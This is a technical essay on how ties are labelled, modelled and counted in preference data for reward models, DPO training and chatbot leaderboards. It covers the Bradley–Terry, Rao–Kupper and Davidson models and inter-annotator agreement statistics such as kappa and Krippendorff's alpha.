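Breaking ties in favour of the shorter response works badly for trade-offs. When one response is clearer and the other more complete, the complete one is usually longer. Annotators who call that a tie and apply the rule will nearly always favour clarity, even though the guideline ranks completeness higher. Whoever wrote the rubric might never notice that the tie-break had reversed the priority order.

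The larger problem is that the final data don't separate these tie-breaks from real preferences. A −1 can mean that the first response was slightly better or that it was equally good but shorter. The written explanations may help distinguish the two, but annotators also mention length when it affected quality. A checkbox marked "tied, chose the shorter" would take a second to tick. The team could then train a reward model with and without those pairs to measure how the rule affects it.

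### When neither response is valid

The HelpSteer guidelines allow annotators to reject both responses by choosing "Neither response is valid". The option is for pairs so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. The 2025 version also requires both responses to score 1 or 2 for helpfulness. The annotator's explanation must then begin by saying that the first response is as unhelpful as the second.

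The boundary is still unclear because a pair with helpfulness scores of 2 and 1 could fit two different rules. Under one, annotators should choose this option if neither response gives a correct answer. Under the other, they should choose "better" if one response is misleading and the other is completely wrong.

This ambiguity matters because a single "neither" label removes the whole item from HelpSteer3. If each annotator used the option by mistake on 3% of pairs, a project would lose about 9% of its items with three annotators and 14% with five, so collecting more labels per item would leave it with fewer items. In 2024, the team appears to have excluded only the "neither" label itself, which left some items with fewer than three usable labels. A sensible compromise would be to remove an item only when at least two annotators choose "neither".

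Removing these pairs also removes information about difficult prompts, where both models are most likely to fail. A reward model may later have to choose the less harmful of two bad answers after training on few such pairs. A guideline can keep that information by having annotators judge separately whether each response is usable and which one is less bad.

### Ties that come from the format

Some ties exist only because of how a project collects its scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses. When the model scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs received equal scores. When it saw both responses together and could answer A, B or tie, it called only 3.9% of the same pairs ties.

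The judge could detect differences between the responses in most of the extra ties. Landesberg looked at 3,662 pairs where the separate scores were equal but the reference scores differed. When the judge compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. The judge used only about 20 of the scale's 101 possible values, so many close responses got the same score.

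*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that LLM judges who rate responses from 1 to 10 often give several candidates the same rating. This tendency may also explain equal ratings in existing datasets. UltraFeedback relies on GPT-4's ratings, and *TODO* counts 17.0% of its pairs as ties, but these ties don't come from GPT-4 comparing the two responses and judging them equal.

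The comparison format can have the opposite problem of too few ties. Asking a judge to compare two responses encourages the judge to find a difference, and even on the easier pairs in Landesberg's test, some of the winners were wrong. A dataset should therefore record whether a judge declared each tie or a program computed it from equal scores. HelpSteer's zero labels also need a note on how they were produced, because they come from averaging labels that disagreed.

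### Prompts with several correct answers

For some prompts, a tie is the right label. "Red" and "green" are equally good replies to "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose most annotators, when they have to choose, pick red because it comes first. A reward model trained on their votes will score red higher, and a chatbot trained on its scores will learn to answer "red" more often. The annotators' preference is real, but it isn't evidence that red is a more correct answer.

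The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests how models score equally acceptable answers. It has 102 prompts, each with several correct and several incorrect answers. A model's score depends on whether it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated correct answers.

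Two invented reward models illustrate the difference:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Green | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Violet | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models pass the first check and score the lowest-scoring correct answer 1.5 points above brown. Model 1 also passes the second check, because its scores for the correct answers are only 0.5 points apart, but Model 2 fails because its scores are 3.5 points apart. A chatbot trained with Model 2 would gain more reward by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet.

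A reward model that is good at picking a single winner won't necessarily score well on Ties. A four-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 93.4 on the original RewardBench, where every item has one winner, but 67.4 on Ties. The best model in Malik and colleagues' main table scored 90.6 on Ties.

Training data can make a large difference to scores on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, separately and together. A model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 and 56.0 with the separate collections and 87.6 with both. However, a model based on Tulu 3 8B scored 57.5 with the better collection and 60.6 with both, so combining data doesn't reliably produce a large improvement.

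Researchers can easily overlook the problem because most evaluations assume one best response. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses RewardBench 2 but leaves out the Ties subset because it doesn't fit the study's evaluation setting. Malik and colleagues, who created RewardBench 2, found that Ties scores correlated less with performance on other tasks. They attribute this to the other tasks not testing the same skill.

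Guidelines can include an instruction to mark prompts that have several equally correct answers. If two responses differ only in which correct answer they give, the annotator should record a tie. If they also differ in clarity or accuracy, the annotator can still choose a winner on those grounds.

### Asking whether each response is acceptable

Open questions about values or customs can also have several good answers, but no answer key can list them all. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which someone could reasonably date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A forced choice between the two would make annotators mark a reasonable answer as worse.

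Chua and colleagues asked people in Malaysia to mark each response as acceptable or not and give a short reason. Participants saw three responses per prompt and could accept all, some or none of them. The final dataset has 20 participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the responses to each prompt.

Participants accepted more than one response 70.1% of the time and rejected all three only 1.9% of the time. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more of the three judges. On 41.1% of prompts, two or more responses tied for the most support. Choosing one winner per prompt would also have understated how acceptable the third response in each set was, because it would have won only 14 prompts although a majority accepted it in 73.

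The 79% figure shows that participants were generous, but it provides little evidence that they agreed on which responses were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 70.1% figure doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on what each person was willing to accept.

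The result may not apply to ordinary prompts. Chua and colleagues chose topics where people's backgrounds might affect their answers, and they told participants to expect disagreement. They also didn't ask which response people preferred, so someone who accepted two responses may still have had a clear favourite.

A preference project could ask annotators to mark each response as acceptable or not, then choose a winner or record no preference. Dai and colleagues similarly asked annotators to mark each response as safe or unsafe before ranking them. The acceptability labels add little time because the annotator has already read both responses.

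If annotators also judge whether each response is acceptable, the team can tell a choice between two good responses from a choice between two bad ones, which a preference label alone can't show. If both explanations of the sky are acceptable and an annotator slightly prefers A, the team can treat the preference as a matter of style. If both are unacceptable and A is slightly better, the team knows that neither is a good example for the chatbot to copy.

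## How tie labels are counted in training and in leaderboards

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, because A's and B's chances of winning always add up to 100%. A project that collects tie labels must therefore drop them, convert them into wins and losses, or use a model with a third outcome.

### Simple conversions

Suppose 100 people compare chatbots A and B. A wins 60 votes, B wins 20, and the other 20 are ties. The size of A's lead depends on what happens to the ties:

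| Treatment of the 20 ties | Wins for A and B | A's win rate | Score gap | Leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60 to 20 | 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| Half a win to each side | 70 to 30 | 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
| A full win to each side | 80 to 40 | 67% | 0.69 | 120 |
| Count them all against A | 60 to 40 | 60% | 0.41 | 70 |

The score gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins, so 60 wins to 20 gives ln 3, or 1.10. The last row is a pessimistic conversion that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses as a stress test. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, describes the other three as standard. Forced choice produces the half-win result on average if annotators who see no difference choose at random.

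The conversion can also change a ranking. Suppose chatbots C and D each face the same opponent 100 times. C wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20, while D wins 30, loses 15 and ties 55. D has the higher win rate when ties are dropped, 67% to 62.5%, but C leads 60% to 57.5% when each tie counts as half a win. Dropping ties favours a model that rarely loses, even if it also rarely wins.

### The Rao–Kupper model

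In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper explained ties by a limit on what a judge can notice. Suppose an annotator perceives the true score gap *d* between two responses plus some random error. Under Bradley–Terry, the annotator picks A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, however small it is. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α. The annotator picks A if the perceived gap is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and calls anything in between a tie. With the same function σ as before, this gives:

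$$P(A)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(B)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A)-P(B)$$

With a threshold of zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With a threshold of ln 3 (about 1.10), two equally good responses tie half the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* uses ln 3 in all its experiments.

### The Davidson model

Davidson started in 1970 from a different requirement. If A's strength is three times B's, A should win three times as often as B, whether or not the judge can also declare a tie. Davidson kept the two strengths *p* from the Bradley–Terry model as weights for the two wins and gave a tie a weight proportional to their geometric mean:

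$$P(A):P(B):P(\text{tie}) \;=\; p_A : p_B : \delta\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}$$

Suppose A has a strength of 4, B has a strength of 1 and δ is 2. The weight of a tie is δ times the geometric mean of the strengths, or 2 × 2 = 4. The weights for an A win, a B win and a tie are therefore 4, 1 and 4, which give probabilities of about 44%, 11% and 44%. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that the geometric mean has the same units as the strengths. Doubling both strengths therefore doubles all three weights and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two responses of equal strength tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), which is one half when δ is 2.

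With both models set so that equal responses tie half the time, they give these probabilities:

| | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap of 0:** A wins | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Tie | – | 50% | 50% |
| B wins | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **Gap of 1:** A wins | 73.1% | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | – | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| B wins | 26.9% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| A's wins per win for B | 2.72 | 4.35 | 2.72 |

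Davidson's model preserves the ratio of A's win probability to B's, but Rao–Kupper's doesn't. When A leads by a gap of 1, B wins mostly when random error slightly outweighs A's advantage. The perceived difference is then small and often falls within Rao–Kupper's threshold for a tie, so the threshold turns more than half of B's wins into ties but only about a third of A's.

The best way to count ties therefore depends on how annotators arrive at them. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the tie rates are those in the table. If annotators behave as Davidson assumed, dropping the ties recovers the true gap, while counting them as half-wins shrinks it to 0.50. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping the ties inflates the gap to 1.47, while counting them as half-wins shrinks it to 0.77. For the vote of 60 to 20 with 20 ties, Davidson's model gives a gap of 1.10, the same as dropping the ties,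 and Rao and Kupper's gives 0.90.

A project could test whether a threshold model or Davidson's model better suits its annotators by showing the same pairs to two groups and offering only one of them a tie option. The result favours the threshold model if the non-tie votes in that group are more lopsided than the forced votes in the other, and Davidson's model if the two ratios match. The test only works if annotators who must choose follow their slight preferences, since choosing at random would also make the forced votes more even.

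With more than two items, the ties affect Davidson's scores as well. Firth and colleagues show that the fit depends only on the total number of ties and on each item's wins plus half its ties. If every pair of items is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting ties as half-wins then gives the same order, and only the gaps between scores differ. Arena's match-ups are not balanced in this way, so its order could depend on which method is used.

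Firth and colleagues also extend the model to choices among three or more items. An annotator who picks the best of three responses can name one winner, a two-way tie or a three-way tie, which makes seven possible outcomes. Each tie gets a weight based on the geometric mean of the responses in it. In a balanced set of comparisons, the league table gives six points for an outright win, three to each response in a two-way tie and two to each in a three-way tie.

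### A poor result for the Davidson model

The Davidson model did badly in Wainer's tests. Wainer ranked machine-learning classifiers by treating each dataset as a match between each pair of classifiers. The largest test had 16 classifiers and 132 datasets. Two classifiers tied if the difference in their accuracy was small compared with its variation between parts of the dataset.

Wainer then checked how well each method reproduced the observed results. In the largest test, 90% prediction intervals from the Davidson model contained 38% of the results. Intervals from the other methods contained 85% when Wainer dropped the ties, 92% when each tie counted as half a win for each side, and 95% when it counted as a full win for both. Wainer had not expected this, since only the Davidson model was designed for ties.

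The result is little evidence about human preferences, because a numerical rule created most of these ties. The software may also contain an error. Wainer labels the printed win formula as the probability of a win when there is no tie, but its denominator includes ties, so it gives the overall probability of a win. Software that applied this formula only to untied comparisons would predict too few wins for both sides. A correct Davidson model predicts untied results exactly as Bradley–Terry does, so it is hard to see why it would reproduce them so much worse than dropping the ties does.

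### Ties in direct preference optimization

Tie-aware models have entered training mainly through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it. For a chatbot π, its starting version π<sub>0</sub> and a constant β, the score gap between the chosen response *y*<sub>c</sub> and the rejected response *y*<sub>r</sub> is:

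$$d=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]$$

The ordinary loss, −log σ(*d*), always falls as the gap grows, so developers tend to discard close pairs. The Llama 3 team, for example, trained only on pairs whose chosen response was "better" or "significantly better". A tie-aware version keeps a similar loss for wins but gives ties the loss −log *P*(tie), which is smallest when the gap is zero.

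*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tests this on translation and summarization. For translation, a model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English.

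For summarization, the researchers used OpenAI's human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They first trained a model on all the pairs, then, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest score gap as a tie. This relabelled about 14,000 pairs as ties, although annotators had named a winner in each.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the chatbots worse at almost every distance from the starting model. Chatbots trained on both tied and clear pairs with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss reached about the same best performance as those trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model.

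The tie-aware chatbots were also better at recognizing ties. The researchers used each chatbot's score gaps to sort 7,960 new translation pairs, half of them tied. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, the chatbot trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version identified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. The ordinary DPO chatbot had learned extreme preferences between nearly equal translations. Its score gaps for them had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version, and a gap of 13.2 amounts to near certainty.

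One comparison is missing. In ordinary DPO, each tied pair counted as a full win for the translation with the slightly higher score. Nobody tried half-wins, which would have told the chatbot that neither response was better. This matters because the experiments set Davidson's δ to 2, and at that value the model simplifies to two Bradley–Terry votes, each at half the gap:

$$P(A)=\sigma(d/2)^2,\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2),\qquad P(B)=\sigma(-d/2)^2$$

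The Davidson loss on a win is therefore twice the ordinary loss at half the gap, and its loss on a tie is the same as one vote for each side, apart from a constant. This makes it equivalent to ordinary DPO with half-wins and half the β. The experiment shows that labelling close pairs as wins is harmful, but the Davidson results are not evidence that a new loss is better than half-wins with a well-chosen β. Of the two tie-aware losses, only Rao–Kupper differs in shape from half-wins, and it performed about as well as Davidson.

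### What forced labels do to learned scores

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* argues that random choices between tied responses distort a reward model's scores. If annotators otherwise follow the Rao–Kupper model, the reward model learns a smaller gap between two responses' scores than the true one, though their order doesn't change. If equal responses would tie half the time, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77, the same as when ties count as half-wins. If they would tie two-thirds of the time, it becomes 0.58.

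The theorem supports a tie option only to the extent that annotators choose at random when forced to pick between responses they would have called tied. Under the Rao–Kupper model, an annotator still perceives some difference below the tie threshold. If annotators follow that faint impression when forced to choose, their choices will match the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the learned gap will be correct.

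The paper proposes a correction for existing forced-choice data that adds an offset to each gap during training. With a small language model of 160 million parameters, the correction raised the share of correctly predicted preferences from 53% to 60%. With a larger model of 2.8 billion parameters, chatbots trained with the offset beat those trained with ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and 54% when Qwen2 was. These win rates exclude ties, the comparisons in which the judge named no winner.

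The researchers also tested a tie-aware loss. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label whether the two responses in each pair of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as tied and Qwen2 marked 3,553. Both models marked ties far less often than people do in Chatbot Arena. The researchers then trained chatbots on data with different shares of tied pairs. As that share rose, chatbots trained with the tie-aware loss did better against those trained with ordinary DPO, and they won clearly when every training pair was a tie.

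That last result is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot trained only on ties with the tie-aware loss should not change at all. DPO starts with a gap of zero for every pair, where this loss is already at its minimum. The comparison was therefore, in effect, between the untrained starting model and one trained on labels for pairs with no clear winner. It shows that training on such labels can do harm, which dropping the pairs would also prevent.

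Both 2024 papers list the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. Every tie in their language experiments came from an automatic metric, a trained model or an LLM judge, which may not match human judgments of when two responses are equally good. Published Chatbot Arena votes would allow a more direct test. A team could train on the same votes three times, once without the ties, once with ties counted as half-wins and once with a tie-aware loss. It would also need to separate ties between good responses from ties between bad ones.

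### What a draw means in an arena

Ties are common in the human votes behind leaderboards, where they are usually called draws. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that accept images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each set.

The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equal, so they lower the higher rating and raise the lower one. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on four rating systems by going through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They ran each system twice, once updating after every vote and once skipping the updates after draws. Both versions still had to predict draws, and did so whenever the two models' chances of winning were close enough.

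Ignoring the draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, the chess system, 1.1% for an online form of Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were small. For example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random had almost no effect, so the gain doesn't come from using less data.

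To find a better explanation of draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user requests from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on requests rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of all votes are draws, then about 48% of votes on the easiest requests are draws. Most other ratings made no significant difference, though draws were less common on the most subjective requests.

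This makes sense because two models that both answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France will usually draw, even if one is much better at everything else. However, the result depends on GPT-4.1's ratings, which the team didn't check against human ratings. The paper also doesn't explain how the team counted votes that both responses were bad, and those votes could reflect difficult requests.

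The gains from ignoring draws may be due more to the rating systems than to the draws themselves. Elo and Bradley–Terry have no separate probability for a draw. At a rating gap of 1, the stronger model's expected score under these systems is 0.73 points per vote, so a draw, worth half a point, falls well short. Under the Davidson model with δ at 2, the expected score is 0.62 because draws are assigned a high probability, so a draw would lower the stronger model's rating by about half as much. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in margin for draws, gained least from ignoring them. Four systems provide weak evidence at best, but the pattern suggests that a better model of draws could recover some information from them.

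### Do closely matched models draw more often?

Tang and colleagues found almost no link between draws and how close two models' ratings were. Draws were about equally common at all rating gaps except the largest tenth of gaps, where they were 4–11% less likely. They conclude that draws mostly reflect the request rather than equal ability.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* seems to find the opposite. Among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 votes that had a winner, the tie rate tended to fall as the stronger model's lead grew (correlation −0.575). The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for the closest pairs. The evidence is thinner, though, because the paper's main analysis has only 34 such pairs and six close ones.

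Much of the conflict could come from the range of models in the data. In the median pair of the 34, the stronger model won 82% of the decisive votes. In the text votes that Tang and colleagues studied, the ratings picked the winner of a decisive vote only about 61% of the time, so most match-ups were probably much closer. The tie models predict that the tie rate varies little among close match-ups. Under the Davidson model with δ at 2, two equal models tie 50% of the time, and models that split decisive votes 61 to 39 tie 49% of the time. At 82 to 18, the rate falls to 43%. Tang and colleagues should therefore have found a nearly flat line even if closeness does affect the tie rate.

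The studies also measured closeness differently. Tang and colleagues used overall ratings, while *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* used the votes between the two models themselves. Two models with similar ratings can still differ consistently on users' requests. The large difference in tie rates, 11.4% against 30–40%, suggests that the studies may also have counted different votes as ties.

The range of models doesn't fully explain the fall from 21.1% to 11.4%, which is steeper than the Davidson model predicts. The close pairs may also have differed in other ways, such as the requests they received. The findings are still compatible, because a draw can be more likely both when the models are similar and when the request is easy.

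A leaderboard could allow for both by letting δ depend on the request. On a question that nearly every model answers correctly, δ and the predicted chance of a draw would be high, so a draw would barely change the ratings. On a difficult request with few draws, a draw would be stronger evidence that the two models are close. This fits Tang and colleagues' recommendation that rating systems take the request into account.

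### How many votes are enough

Ties also affect how many votes a project needs to detect a real preference. Let Δ be the stronger model's share of decisive votes minus one half. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives this approximation for the number of decisive votes:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\Delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\Delta^2}$$

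Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes. Ties add to the total, because annotators spend time on them too:

| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed if 35% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 42 | 65 |
| 60% | 260 | 400 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 1,620 |
| 52% | 6,600 | 10,100 |

A comparison with a few hundred votes can miss a 55% preference, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equal.

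The paper also reports that counting ties raises the number of votes needed. For the pair at the 10th percentile, the lead was 13.3 percentage points without ties, 10.5 with half-wins and 9.3 under the pessimistic conversion. By the formula, these leads require about 150, 240 and 300 votes. (The paper's own figures are 186, 300 and 385, which don't match its formula.)

Most of the increase from 150 to 240 votes with half-wins is an artifact of the calculation. The 150 excludes ties while the 240 includes them, and the formula overstates how much half-wins vary because it treats every vote as a full win or loss. In the example with 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties, A leads by 40 votes whether or not the ties count. The ties also add no random variation to that lead, so it is about 4.5 standard errors either way. Counting ties as half-wins instead of dropping them therefore changes A's estimated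 win rate but not the strength of the evidence that A is ahead.

The paper recommends a pilot of 30–100 decisive votes to estimate the lead before paying for a full study. In one of its examples, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full study of about 730 votes. But the standard error with 50 votes is about seven percentage points, so the true share could easily be 63%, which would require only about 160 votes, or 50%, in which case no number of votes would be enough. A pilot of that size can identify a large difference, but it can't reliably estimate how many votes a small one would require.

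Choosing different prompts can help more than adding votes. The same paper compares Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts, and finds that the winner varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the arena. A team that wants to know which of two models is better could also leave out very easy requests, which people often label as ties. The result would then apply only to harder requests.

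## Measuring agreement between annotators

Careless labels do more harm in a training set with three labels per pair than in an arena that collects thousands of votes, so the makers of such training sets usually report inter-annotator agreement. This measures the extent to which different people give the same labels to the same items. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. In OpenAI's summarization project, for example, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

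Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who tossed coins to choose between A and B would agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement. *P*<sub>e</sub> is chance agreement, or how often the two annotators would match if each kept to their usual mix of labels without looking at the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

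Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, first with two options and then with a tie option that each of them uses a fifth of the time:

| | A or B, used 50/50 | A, B or tie, used 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 | 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.20² = 0.36 |
| Kappa | 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.64 = 0.58 |

Adding the tie option raises kappa from 0.46 to 0.58, although the annotators agree no more often than before. With ties allowed, raw agreement would have to drop to about 65% to bring kappa back to 0.46.

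Agreement often drops when annotators can choose a tie, because a third option gives them another way to differ. In Hui and Berberich's experiment, agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.25 when workers could call two web pages equivalent. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but they named opposite winners on just 10%. On the other 46%, one chose a winner and the other a tie. A project with a tie option should therefore report how often annotators name opposite winners, as well as kappa.

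### When nearly all the labels are the same

Kappa can also fall to 0 when annotators almost always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a person's stored preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but because the first annotator accepted every pair, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was exactly 0. On another question, where the answers split about evenly, the same two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time and had a kappa of 0.985.

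A zero like this means the sample had too little variety to test the annotators. This can easily happen with safety labels, or with a rarely used option such as "neither response is valid". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, lists Gwet's AC1 as an alternative that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and would be above 0.99 for the 200 matched pairs.

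### Ordered scales, larger groups and missing labels

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. On a scale from 1 to 5, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out, it penalizes a 4 against a 5 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The quadratic version, which is common for preference strengths, compares the squared differences between two annotators' labels with those expected by chance:

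$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{average squared difference observed}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

On HelpSteer's scale from −3 to +3, quadratically weighted kappa assigns a penalty of 36 when two annotators choose −3 and +3, and a penalty of 4 when they choose −1 and +1. The penalty is also 4 when they choose −1 and −3, even though they agree on the winner. Weighted kappa therefore combines disagreement about the winner with disagreement about the strength of the preference, so teams that care about the winner should measure agreement on it separately.

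The scikit-learn library, which Wang and colleagues cite for their 2024 calculation, counts the steps between categories and ignores their numerical values. HelpSteer's scale has no zero, so unless the analyst adds one, a disagreement between −1 and +1 counts as one step, the same as a disagreement between −1 and −2.

Cohen's statistics are for two people who label the same items. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five on each item. Krippendorff's alpha suits such a project better:

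$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average expected by chance. Alpha uses whatever labels an item has, so it doesn't matter that most annotators skipped most items. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For winners, a mismatch can count as 1 and a match as 0. For strengths, the usual choice is the squared difference.

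| Statistic | Annotators | Missing labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two at a time | No | Unordered |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Unordered |
| Weighted kappa | Two | No | Ordered |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, the same number on every item | No | Unordered |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Unordered, ordered or numerical |

For two annotators with complete, unordered labels, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though James calls them equivalent. Alpha pools the two annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement, while kappa keeps them separate, so the results differ if one annotator chooses "tie" far more often than the other.

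When more than two annotators judge the same item, a small majority can mean that most pairs of annotators disagree. If five annotators split three to two over the sky pair, only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree, or 40%. A four-to-one split gives 60%.

### How filtering raises kappa

Many published agreement figures describe labels that have already been filtered. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three closest labels per item and dropped items on which even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after they also removed items whose labels averaged out to zero. They describe 0.489 as moderate agreement and 0.878 as strong.

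The sky pair shows why the number rises. Its five labels were −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2, and the average squared difference between any two of them is 5.4. For the three closest labels, −2, −1 and −1, the average is 0.67. Dropping the other two labels therefore removes almost 90% of the measured disagreement, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

Filtering can even produce high agreement from random labels. Suppose three people choose among the six HelpSteer labels with a die, and the project applies the same rules to their answers:

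| Labels included | HelpSteer2-Preference | Three people rolling dice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.489 | 0 |
| Without outliers and wide disagreements | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| Also without zero averages | 0.878 | 0.86 |

If the software treats −1 and +1 as neighbours, labels chosen by dice still reach kappas of 0.76 and 0.77. A kappa above 0.8 after filtering is therefore almost no evidence that people applied the guideline well. It measures how similar the retained labels are, and the filter largely guarantees that similarity.

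The raw agreement score of 0.489 distinguishes HelpSteer's annotators from random labelling. The share of discarded items can also help, since Wang and colleagues discarded 10% of their items for wide disagreement, and with random labels they would have discarded 72%. But with five labels per item, they would discard none even if the labels were random, because at least three of any five labels fall on the same side of the scale, where they are at most two points apart.

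HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 was also calculated after filtering, and Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to that filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control. Their table compares it with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, which it lists as having 9,125 items. That count includes items that averaged zero, but the earlier paper excluded them when calculating the 0.878. The difference of 0.012 is not reliable evidence of whether the newer, longer guideline worked better.

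Weighted kappa also rises when labels are more spread out, because chance disagreement is then larger. In HelpSteer3 it was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for languages other than English. The published standard deviations imply that the average squared difference between two retained labels was roughly 0.9 in both subsets. The multilingual annotators therefore probably disagreed about as much as the others, and their kappa was lower mainly because they used strong labels less often.

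### One label or an average of several

Filtering isn't the only way to make a final label more dependable. Averaging more labels also reduces random error, and a standard formula from psychology, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts by how much. If one label has reliability *R*, the average of *k* labels has:

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Wong and Paritosh argue in *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) that a project that uses aggregated labels should report the reliability of the aggregate. Quadratic-weighted kappa can be used as the single-label reliability *R*, so the raw value of 0.489 from HelpSteer2-Preference implies a reliability of about 0.74 for an average of three labels and 0.83 for five, without discarding any labels. These estimates assume that annotators make independent errors. Averaging does not remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers.

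For spoken responses, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) finds that moderate reliability takes three to four raters per item and good reliability takes nine. With the conventional thresholds of 0.5 for moderate and 0.75 for good, these figures are consistent with a single-rater reliability of about 0.25. Three labels per item, the minimum in HelpSteer, would then be barely enough for moderate reliability.

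### Do people agree more when they compare?

Teams often justify pairwise comparison by saying that people agree more about which response is better than about what score each one deserves. Testing this properly requires the same people to judge the same items both ways.

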